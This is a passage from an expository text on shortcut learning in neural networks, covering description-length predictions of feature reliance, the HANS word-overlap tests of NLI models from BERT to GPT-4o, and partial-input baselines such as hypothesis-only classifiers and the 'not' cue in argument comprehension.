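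To predict when a network would switch, the team first measured each route separately. They made versions of the data with every feature shuffled except one, trained networks on more and more of these examples, and calculated the model's description length from how quickly the networks improved. They then measured the length of the labels' description on the original data, given each network. They also included networks that had only partly learned a feature, such as some crude geometric properties of the digits, because a partial rule has a shorter description. For each dataset size, they predicted that a network would take the route with the shortest total description.

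They then trained new networks on the original data, with all the features present, and tested which feature each network relied on. They shuffled one feature among the test pictures, for instance by giving each digit the colour of another, and measured how far accuracy fell. This is a cue intervention, like cutting out the source tag, but on a whole test set. They also used test sets in which only one feature still predicted the label. The observed switching point was the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

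In scenario A, the networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many. When colour was less reliable, they switched to shape with fewer examples, as the formula predicts. Across all the configurations tested in both scenarios, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The predicted values were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee, since it would be the same if every prediction were ten times too large.

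The result is good evidence that the trade-off between model cost and label cost determines which feature these networks use. The predictions could have failed, because they came from networks with only one useful feature to learn, while the networks in the test had several. The method is impractical for forecasting because it takes many more training runs than training the network and testing it, and it requires knowing the cues beforehand.

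The predicted switch was abrupt, but the networks switched gradually and used both features for a while. Marty and colleagues attribute this difference to their assumption that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features. They call this assumption their main limitation, because real tasks usually have several partly reliable features that interact and may be impossible to separate. They also used only small fully connected networks and simple pictures, because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

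Training time could be another limitation. Marty and colleagues trained each network until it stopped improving. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) gave networks a different task, in which the label depends on whether a hidden half of the input's bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With 18-bit inputs and a fixed number of training steps, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) was right on 75.7% of new inputs after training on 8,000 examples, but on only 50.1% after training on 80,000. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the network trained on 80,000 examples got every answer right. More data therefore favours the more complex rule only if the network also trains long enough to learn it.

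### When the spurious cue costs more to learn

In scenario B, a network needs fewer examples to learn the digits' shapes than to learn the spurious route, which requires memorising a hundred arbitrary watermark patterns and combining them with colour. As the dataset grew, the networks first came to rely on shape, then switched to the watermarks once there were enough examples to make memorising them worthwhile. The switch to watermarks took more data when the bank of patterns was larger and less when the shapes were less reliable.

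In scenario A the shortcut is easy, as shortcuts are often said to be. In scenario B the spurious cue is not easy, but a network may still adopt it because it predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does. Looking up a memorised pattern is arguably less sophisticated than recognising a shape, so the watermark explanation is lower than the competence explanation. But its rule is longer, like that of the driver who has memorised a separate list of turns for every street closure.

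*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) gives similar examples from GPT-2, an early language model. It reports description lengths for pairs of features, each pairing the feature the task was about with a spurious one the researchers had added. In five of the ten tasks, the spurious feature took more bits than the task feature, in one case 897 against 159.

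Marty and colleagues conclude that there can be too much data as well as too little. Below a lower threshold the network uses the simple shortcut, and above an upper one it uses the complex cue, so limiting the data can keep it using the sound rule. This is hard in practice, because finding the upper threshold requires isolating the complex cue, and anyone who can do that could remove it from the data instead.

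### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) had already separated the two things the formula weighs. It calls them predictivity, how often a feature indicates the right label, and availability, how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Low predictivity raises the label cost, and low availability raises the model cost, although the paper did not measure availability in bits.

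They trained networks on 3,200 examples, each a list of 100 numbers with two features mixed into it. The core feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time. They made the other feature, the shortcut, more available by multiplying its signal. Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would rely somewhat on the shortcut, so they counted only a network's additional reliance as bias.

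When both features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong, they relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the available feature, while linear models had little. Hermann and colleagues also proved that a simplified two-layer network has this bias if it uses a common nonlinear unit, but not if it is linear.

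They found the same tendency in images. A network classifying images that contained a circle and a square relied more on whichever shape was larger, even when that shape predicted the class less reliably. Networks classifying the land birds and waterbirds relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them more accurate on birds shown outside their usual habitat.

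The two accounts differ on what happens as data accumulates. In the formula, low availability is a fixed penalty that matters less with every new example. The proof by Hermann and colleagues has no term for the number of examples, so it gives no reason to expect the bias to fade. Their experiments with lists of numbers all used datasets of the same size, so they cannot show whether it does.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how well a cue predicted the correct label during early training. They laid textures over small photographs of ten kinds of object, matching texture to object in a chosen share of them. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the texture belonged to a different kind of object.

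| Training pictures with a matching texture | Correct on conflicting pictures | Correct after one further round with a highly reliable texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is what the formula predicts. A texture that always matches leaves no label errors for object recognition to correct, however many examples there are. Degrading the pictures did not help as long as the texture remained reliable. The right-hand column shows that an unreliable texture in early training gave little lasting protection, and after 48 rounds every network followed the texture completely. Park and colleagues conclude that a cue has to stay unreliable throughout training. Their textures were artificial, and they do not claim that ordinary photographs contain equivalent cues.

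### Short to learn and short to state

The formula measures what is short for a particular network to learn. Someone explaining the trained network wants a theory that is short to state, which can be a different one.

One reason is that the two lengths measure descriptions of different data. The label cost counts the bits needed to correct a rule's predictions of the *right* labels, while an explanation of a network has to account for the network's *own* answers, including the wrong ones. In scenario A, "green means below 5" gets about a quarter of the labels wrong. But if a network has learned only colour, the same rule predicts all its answers, so it explains the network very well despite being a poor rule for the task.

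The other reason is that the network and the observer start with different resources. The rule in Paren's task is to check whether 11 particular bits of a 22-bit input contain an odd number of ones. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 bits from 22, so 20 bits are enough to specify which ones matter, and the rest of the rule fits in one sentence. Yet with 8,000 examples, a simple fully connected network could reliably learn such rules only for inputs of up to 16 bits, and it needed 80,000 examples to reach 22. If a network is still guessing after 8,000 labels, encoding those labels with its predictions takes about 8,000 bits.

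The opposite can happen too. If someone rearranged the pixels of every digit in the same random way, a person would see only noise. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, showed that the rearrangement makes no difference to a fully connected network trained with standard methods, because such a network has no information about which pixels are neighbours. Marty and colleagues used networks of this kind, so the scrambled digits should have the same model cost as the originals. An observer explaining the network's answers in terms of digit shapes would also have to specify the rearrangement, which takes almost 8,800 bits for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

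The watermarks show how a short theory can hide a long mechanism. "It looks up the watermark" is five words, but the network has to store the equivalent of a hundred 32-pixel patterns, or 3,200 bits if listed directly. The five words identify the kind of cue the network uses, but predicting its answer to a particular picture requires the list. Morgan made the same point about explanations that credit a dog with reasoning.

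For any two programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the same data differ by at most a constant, whatever the data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) state this theorem in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* and explain why it does not help much here. It concerns the shortest program that exists, which a learner with limited computing power may be unable to find. The output of a good random-number generator, for example, has a very short program but looks like pure noise to any practical observer without the key. The constant can also be larger than the difference at issue. In the invented example, the 8,800 bits for the rearranged pixels would far exceed the 900-bit gap between the shortcut and the sound rule.

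How short a rule is to learn also depends on the network. Paren found that transformers coped better than simpler networks with noisy labels but worse with rules that involve many bits. Previous training matters too. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned part of what a complex rule requires, and Donoway and colleagues similarly distinguish bringing out an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. For example, recognising horses probably took less new learning for the network already trained on ImageNet than for the Fisher vector classifier, though "it recognises horses" is an equally short description of both.

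The two kinds of length agree when the network can extract a cue easily, the observer can describe it simply, and the trained network follows it with few exceptions. Colour in scenario A meets these conditions as long as the dataset is small. The source tag meets them for the tagged pictures, but not for the classifier as a whole. When any condition fails, an investigator cannot infer from a short description that a network would have learned the rule easily, or from fast learning that a short description exists. The investigator can still use the formula to decide where to look. A network trained on few examples is more likely to depend on a cue that is easy to extract, while one trained on many may have learned a cue that is harder to extract but predicts the labels better than the intended feature does.

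## Language inference models that relied on word overlap

The experimenters planted every cue in the coloured-digit task, but cues in a collection of sentences can also arise from the writers' habits. Researchers found one such cue in datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Given a premise and a hypothesis, a model should answer "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the matter open. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me", while a premise that someone lives in Carrollton leaves open whether they have a house there.

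McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, describe how a model could get answers right in this task without understanding both sentences. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", it still contains every word of the hypothesis but no longer entails it.

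### Three nested heuristics

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models learn three rules of thumb, or heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause. The table shows an invented example of each heuristic failing, and the number of training pairs that support and contradict it.

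| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The nurse thanked the pilot. | The pilot thanked the nurse. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The nurse beside the pilot smiled. | The pilot smiled. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the pilot smiled, the nurse left. | The pilot smiled. | 1,004 | 58 |

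Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. In the bottom row, "the pilot smiled" is a clause of the premise, so it is also an unbroken run of words, and all its words are in the premise. In the middle row, the same three words form an unbroken run but not a grammatical unit, because "beside the pilot" modifies "the nurse". In the top row, all the words are in the premise, but in a different order. Likewise, the 2,158 pairs include the 1,274, which include the 1,004.

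The counts come from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a dataset with 392,702 training pairs. Paid workers wrote hypotheses for each premise, and reusing the premise's words may have been the easiest way to write an entailed one. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. That leaves 128 pairs, so a rule that used grammar would have saved very few bits in encoding the labels.

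Only 2,419 MNLI training pairs (0.6%) have complete overlap, so the strict heuristics cannot explain a model's score on MNLI as a whole. They describe what the model does when overlap is complete. For other pairs it must use something else, such as a looser version of the same cue or the wording of the hypothesis alone. A looser version can work to some extent. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set of inference questions about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a test of a rule that answers "entailment" for the highest overlap, "contradiction" for the middle range and "neutral" for the lowest. The rule's F1 score, which counts both missed and wrongly assigned labels, was 57% before the researchers filtered the questions and 40% on the hardest set afterwards.

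### A test set of counter-examples

To find out whether models had learned the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They kept the three groups separate, so no pair in the overlap group also fit the subsequence heuristic.

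HANS uses a vocabulary in which the people and actions can combine in any way, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "the book read the student". For templates that depend on how a particular verb works, HANS uses only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each relevant construction. It combines "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label, "non-entailment", so guessing scores 50%.

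The source tag experiments changed the cue but left the horse the same. In HANS, the cue is word overlap, which is complete in every pair, and only the correct answer varies. A model that follows overlap will therefore answer "entailment" every time, getting all the entailed pairs right and all the others wrong.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention matches words between the two sentences and ignores word order. ESIM reads the words in order, and SPINN also receives a diagram of each sentence's grammar. Google's language model BERT had already learned from a large amount of text by predicting hidden words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

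| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed: overlap | HANS, not entailed: subsequence | HANS, not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Online workers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so difficulty alone does not explain why the models' errors were so one-sided.

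The overlap explanation and the competence explanation predict the same answers for the entailed pairs, so only the non-entailed half of HANS can distinguish them. The overlap explanation has fewer exceptions when a model gets fewer than half of the non-entailed pairs right. BERT got about 12% of them right, and the other models got fewer. Over the whole of HANS, the overlap explanation fails to predict about 7% of BERT's answers, and the competence explanation about 45%.

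The explanation "it always answers 'entailment'" is even shorter and fits the behaviour on HANS equally well. But a model that did this would get only about a third of MNLI right, so the explanation has to include word overlap to cover both datasets.

### Does overlap fit every case?

Lexical overlap is the shortest of the three heuristics to state, because the other two add a condition. It is also the lowest, since a model can apply it without any information about word order, while the constituent heuristic requires some analysis of grammar. It is the only one that explains the failures in all three groups. It must be the right explanation for Decomposable Attention, which has no access to word order. ESIM has that access, but nothing in its scores suggests that it used word order.

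BERT's results varied more. It got every pair wrong when the subject and object traded places or the passive was misleading, but it got 39% right when the premise joined two people with "and", as in rejecting "The actor saw the doctor" after "The actor and the doctor saw the artist". However, it also rejected 23% of the "and" pairs it should have accepted, so it was not much more likely to reject a pair when rejection was correct.

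Conditional clauses are a better exception. BERT correctly inferred from "Because the banker ran" that the banker ran, and it made no mistakes on pairs of this kind. When the clause began with a word such as "unless" or "if", BERT correctly rejected half of the hypotheses that repeated the clause. But it got none right when the hypothesis repeated the main clause. For example, given the premise that the lawyer danced if the doctor resigned, it concluded that the lawyer danced.

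BERT also did worse on the subsequence group than on the constituent group, though the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence sentences may be harder, or that a model can follow a general rule and make exceptions for special cases. Some of the subsequence sentences also confuse people. In an earlier experiment, some readers of "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin.

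Joshi, Pan and He (2022) raise a more fundamental objection in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, arguing that overlap is relevant to the answer. If one sentence entails another and they share most of their words, replacing a shared word with an unrelated one will usually break the entailment, so even an ideal reader has to attend to the shared words. In their terms, overlap is necessary for the prediction but not sufficient, whereas the source tag was neither. The models wrongly treated overlap as sufficient.

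Joshi and colleagues also compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. BERT got 82.5% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs right but only 12.9% of those in HANS. RoBERTa-large, a larger model of the same type, got 93.6% and 56.2% right, respectively. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to constructions in HANS that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably".

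The claim that BERT accepts any hypothesis with high overlap thus has many exceptions. The MNLI pairs don't cleanly test understanding either, because up to a fifth of the words in the hypothesis can be new, and a new "not" or "never" may be enough to indicate the answer. A more accurate explanation is that BERT relies on overlap when it finds no other familiar cue. This is longer than "it uses overlap", but it is still a lower explanation than understanding and covers the results on both datasets.

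### One hundred copies of BERT

The evidence so far comes mostly from single training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. All started with the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the classifier, a small component added to turn BERT's output into one of the three labels.

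| Percentage correct | Lowest copy | Mean | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS overlap pairs, entailed | 93 | 96 | 98 |
| HANS overlap pairs, not entailed | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| of these, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| of these, passives | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| HANS subsequence pairs, not entailed | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS constituent pairs, not entailed | 3 | 13 | 24 |

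The 100 copies behaved similarly on ordinary data, where all of them were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs and all were wrong on another 526. On the misleading overlap pairs, their accuracy ranged from nearly zero to slightly above 50%.

This makes a cue in the training data weaker evidence that a model has learned the matching rule. The counts of supporting and contradicting pairs were the same for every copy, yet some copies followed overlap almost without exception and others relied on it much less. The counts show that the heuristic works on the training data, but only testing a particular copy can show how far that copy learned it. Someone who saw only the BERT from the original HANS experiment, which got no swapped pairs right, might wrongly conclude that this type of model always ignores who did what to whom. But none of the copies handled the misleading passives, so failing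 on those does seem typical of BERT trained on MNLI.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many settings of the weights that fit the training data equally well, so small accidents decide which one a copy reaches. Two rules may have nearly the same total description length. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later research that found the better and worse copies in separate "basins" of the loss landscape. The landscape maps each setting of the weights to its training error, and a basin is a region of low error surrounded by higher error.

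Some of the better copies may not have learned grammar. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that models which do well on the pairs that violate a heuristic tend to do worse on the pairs that follow it, so some of the improvement could come from rejecting more hypotheses of every kind. The paper conjectures that models which avoid the constituent heuristic have failed to learn syntax rather than learned a better rule. For the overlap pairs, a greater tendency to reject hypotheses can explain only a small part of the variation, because even the copy that did worst on the entailed pairs got 93% of them right.

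### Missing evidence or missing ability

A model can fail HANS because it cannot represent the grammar, or because nothing in its training data showed that grammar mattered for the task. "Right for the Wrong Reasons", the paper that introduced HANS, attributes such failures largely to the data. Other researchers had found that BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects.

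To test this, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data. BERT and ESIM then got nearly all of HANS right. Decomposable Attention still got only 26% of the misleading overlap pairs right, as expected of a model that ignores word order, so the same failure had different causes in different models.

The retrained models might have memorised the templates, so the team repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT got every swapped pair right without having seen any in training. But when the added pairs included only entailed passives, BERT accepted all the misleading ones, and when they included only misleading passives, it rejected all the entailed ones. It had apparently learned to judge these pairs by their passive form, which is another shortcut. The counter-examples also helped on a separate set of comparisons, such as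 whether one animal is nastier than another. BERT's accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer counter-examples and made them from sentences in MNLI. For instance, they turned "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair as not entailed. If BERT already had the grammatical information but had not connected it with the task, a few such pairs should help with other constructions too. If it lacked the information, it would have to learn each construction separately, from many more examples.

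Adding 1,215 swapped pairs raised BERT's accuracy on misleading overlap pairs from 28% to 73% and left its MNLI score unchanged. Just 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training data, were enough for BERT to get all of HANS's swapped pairs right. The largest set also raised accuracy from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on those with prepositional phrases, although the added pairs targeted neither construction. Shuffling the words at random did not help. Accuracy on the misleading passives rose only from about 1% to 13%, so BERT may have lacked the information needed to handle them.

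Most of the failure therefore came from evidence missing from the training data. The overlap explanation still correctly describes what BERT did when trained on MNLI alone, but it does not support the claim that BERT could not have used grammar for this task.

### Later language models

Models trained mainly on MNLI still fail when word overlap is misleading. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the misleading overlap pairs. The paper's method for finding and correcting shortcuts raised the second figure to 54.3%, with a spread of almost 19 points either way across three training runs. Newer models can also be vulnerable if they learn the task from a small dataset. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA and a Qwen model trained on a small part of MNLI got 39.2% and 45.1% of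 the non-entailed HANS pairs right. Both scores are below half, so word overlap still explains more of these answers than competence does, but it leaves many more unexplained than it did for BERT. Using statements about the task in ordinary language as a training signal raised the scores to 47.5% and 50.3%.

Larger models generally do better. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that both size and training time help. Since then, researchers have mostly tested general-purpose language models by prompting them with instructions and a few worked examples, without further training on MNLI. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) gave ten models eight MNLI examples each and tested them on 600 HANS pairs. In some prompts, the examples included a written analysis of the sentences, and the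 model had to write one before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Entailed | Not entailed | Entailed, with analysis | Not entailed, with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 | 82 | 99 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 | 91 | 97 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 | 100 | 46 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 69 | 68 | 79 |

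Without the analysis, eight of the ten models got more than half of the non-entailed pairs right, so the competence explanation had fewer exceptions for them, though it still had many. GPT-4 got 94% of the misleading overlap pairs right but only about half of the misleading subsequence and constituent pairs. Neither word overlap alone nor a general mastery of grammar explains that pattern.

With the plain examples, GPT-3 rejected most hypotheses, including 44% of the entailed ones. When it also had to write an analysis, it accepted almost all of them, as a model using the overlap heuristic would. An explanation of a prompted model's answers may therefore hold for one prompt but not another, even though the weights are the same.

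Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six Llama and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. All six did poorly on HANS when the prompt had no examples and much better with even one. HANS has been public since 2019, so its answers could be in a newer model's training data. However, Madaan and colleagues found little or no overlap with HANS in the text used to train two Llama-style models of their own.

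The best recent result is for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* that it got 82% of HANS and 91% of MNLI right without being given any examples. Even if all its HANS errors were on non-entailed pairs, it would have got 64% of those pairs right. The overlap explanation therefore fails to predict at least 32% of its answers, while the competence explanation fails to predict 18%. BERT, retrained in the same study, answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS. Overlap thus no longer explains most of what a large general-purpose model does on this test. Developers rarely publish inference scores for new models, but the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o and would probably do better.

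Small general-purpose models are harder to judge. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 1B scores 52.3% on HANS. A model that always followed overlap would score 50%, as would one that guessed. Telling the two apart would require separate scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs.

A higher score on HANS does not always mean better understanding. When Min, Yang and Wein gave GPT-4o a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the text, its HANS score rose from 82% to 87% but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. They found that the diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, which made the model more likely to reject a hypothesis. This improved its accuracy on the misleading pairs in HANS but reduced it on other pairs.

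Word overlap may still influence large models somewhat. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tended to be less accurate on inference questions about metaphors when the sentences shared fewer words. Accuracy also tended to be lower for longer sentences, and pairs with little overlap may simply be harder. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the overlap while keeping the meaning and difficulty the same.

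## Test questions that can be answered from part of the text

McCoy and colleagues could build HANS only because they already suspected that models relied on word overlap. A partial-input test can reveal cues that nobody has thought of. The investigator hides text that is necessary for properly solving each question, then measures how well a model does with the rest. If the model clearly beats chance, the remaining text must contain something that correlates with the right answer.

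### Guessing the label from one sentence

In natural language inference, nobody can know whether "The man is asleep" should count as entailed, contradicted or neutral without seeing the premise. But Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 67.0% right on SNLI, a predecessor of MNLI with about 570,000 pairs. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI the classifier scored 53.9%, against 35.4% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network on ten datasets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and significantly beat the most common label on six of the ten.

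Many of the cues came from the way paid workers wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, each worker saw the caption of a photograph and had to write one sentence that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). An easy way to contradict a caption about an activity is to write that the person is asleep. Poliak and colleagues counted 108 uses of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions, and 52 of "Nobody", all in contradictions. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. For neutral sentences, workers often added a purpose or a reason. For entailed ones, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument".

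The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their example was a caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral one. Gururangan and colleagues found "animal" and "outdoors" among the words most strongly associated with entailment. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also guess the labels of hypotheses written by language models rather than by workers.

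No single word explains these scores, because even the most predictive words were not very frequent. Length and grammar were also cues. In SNLI, about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. In another dataset, where a program had swapped words for supposed synonyms, bad grammar often revealed which hypotheses were not entailed. Some of the success came from general knowledge. One dataset asks whether a participant in a described event was sentient, and the network correctly classified "experts" as sentient and "the campaign" as not sentient without being given the description.

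### The word "not" in argument comprehension

The best-known case of a single telltale word comes from the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, or unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to the claim. The model has to pick the warrant that supports the claim. The other warrant would turn the same reason into an argument against it. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, give an example along these lines:

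| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google |
| Correct warrant | Other search engines don't redirect to Google |
| Wrong warrant | All other search engines redirect to Google |

Guessing scores 50%, and people without training in the task average about 80%. In an earlier competition, only one system scored above 60%. Niven and Kao trained BERT 20 times on the task's 1,210 training items. The best run scored 77% on the test set, and the median was 71%. They found this suspicious because the items seem to require knowledge of the world that nobody had supplied, such as how redirection between search engines bears on a monopoly.

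They looked for words that could give the answer away and measured each word's *coverage* and *productivity*. Coverage is the share of items in which the word appears in only one of the two warrants, so that a model could use it to choose between them. Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the word is correct. The strongest cue was "not".

From these two numbers one can calculate the score of a model that picks the warrant with "not" whenever only one has it, and guesses otherwise:

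score = coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) × ½

| Items | Coverage of "not" | Productivity of "not" | Score from "not" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 66% | 65% | 59.9% |
| Validation | 44% | 62% | 55.3% |
| Test | 77% | 52% | 51.5% |
| All | 64% | 61% | 57.0% |

On the test set, then, following "not" alone scores only 1.5 points above guessing, while BERT's best run scored 27 points above guessing. Even a model that followed "not" wherever it could and answered every other item correctly would score only 0.40 + 0.23, or 63%. To reach 77%, BERT must have correctly chosen against "not" in at least 14% of the items. The very short explanation "it looks for 'not'" therefore cannot be the right one for this model.

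Niven and Kao found other useful cues besides "not", including the words "is", "do" and "are", and pairs such as "will not". The items that were easy for BERT depended less on "not" than the items that were easy for simpler models, so they concluded that BERT had learned when to ignore the word. They proposed that BERT used some combination of such cues. To support this, they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the rest of the argument (the claim and the reason), and its best run still scored 71%.

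They accounted for the remaining six points by training BERT on the warrants and the reason, which raised the best score by four points, and on the warrants and the claim, which raised it by two. This sum is weak evidence because it combines the best of many runs from separately trained models, and the median score for each pairing was lower than the median with warrants alone.

A second dataset provides much better evidence. For every item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. For example, if the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the supporting warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so a model that chooses by the warrants' wording alone will pick the same one both times and score exactly 50%. After training on the original items, BERT scored 53% on this mirrored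 set in its best run, with a median of 50.5%. A model that followed the arguments should have done about as well on the negated claims as on the originals.

The mirrored set therefore supports the explanation that BERT chose between warrants using some set of word cues. This explanation is lower than argument comprehension but longer than "it looks for 'not'", which, like the source tag, explains only part of the performance. The word-cue explanation correctly predicts the collapse on the mirrored set, but predicting which warrant BERT will pick in a given item would require a list of the words, their weights and the cases in which one overrides another. Niven and Kao did not produce that list.

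### An available cue may go unused

The researchers trained one BERT on warrants alone, which scored 71%, and another on whole items, which scored 77%. The first never saw the argument, so it could learn only from cues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that a successful partial-input test shows that a cue exists, but not that models use it. The mirrored dataset provides that missing evidence for argument comprehension because it tests the model trained on whole items.

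Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs for natural language inference into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. ESIM, one of the models later tested on HANS, got 92.6% of the easy SNLI pairs and 71.3% of the hard ones right. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypotheses. But a model that answered as the hypothesis-only classifier did would get none of the hard pairs right. Since a third of the pairs were hard, the explanation that ESIM answered this way fails to predict at least 28% of its answers, while the competence explanation fails to predict 14%. The cues may well have helped ESIM, though the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

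Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models use the context when they have it. They compared the model to a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. Without the context, the person has to use the giveaways, but with it they may still learn the task properly. The researchers took pairs whose labels a simple model could get from surface cues, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a caption about a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the new caption, the ox carries her across the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed.

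Srikanth and Rudinger made 300 such pairs from SNLI and 300 from a related task of judging whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A model that always gave the label suggested by the unchanged sentence would get nearly all of them wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary data, which contains the giveaways, got about 73% of the SNLI pairs and 75% of the others right. A classifier that used only words and short phrases got 16% and 24%. RoBERTa therefore used the context, but not equally well in every case. It was right only 42% of the time when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailed one. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input tests "agnostic warning signs", which can raise a suspicion but cannot confirm it.

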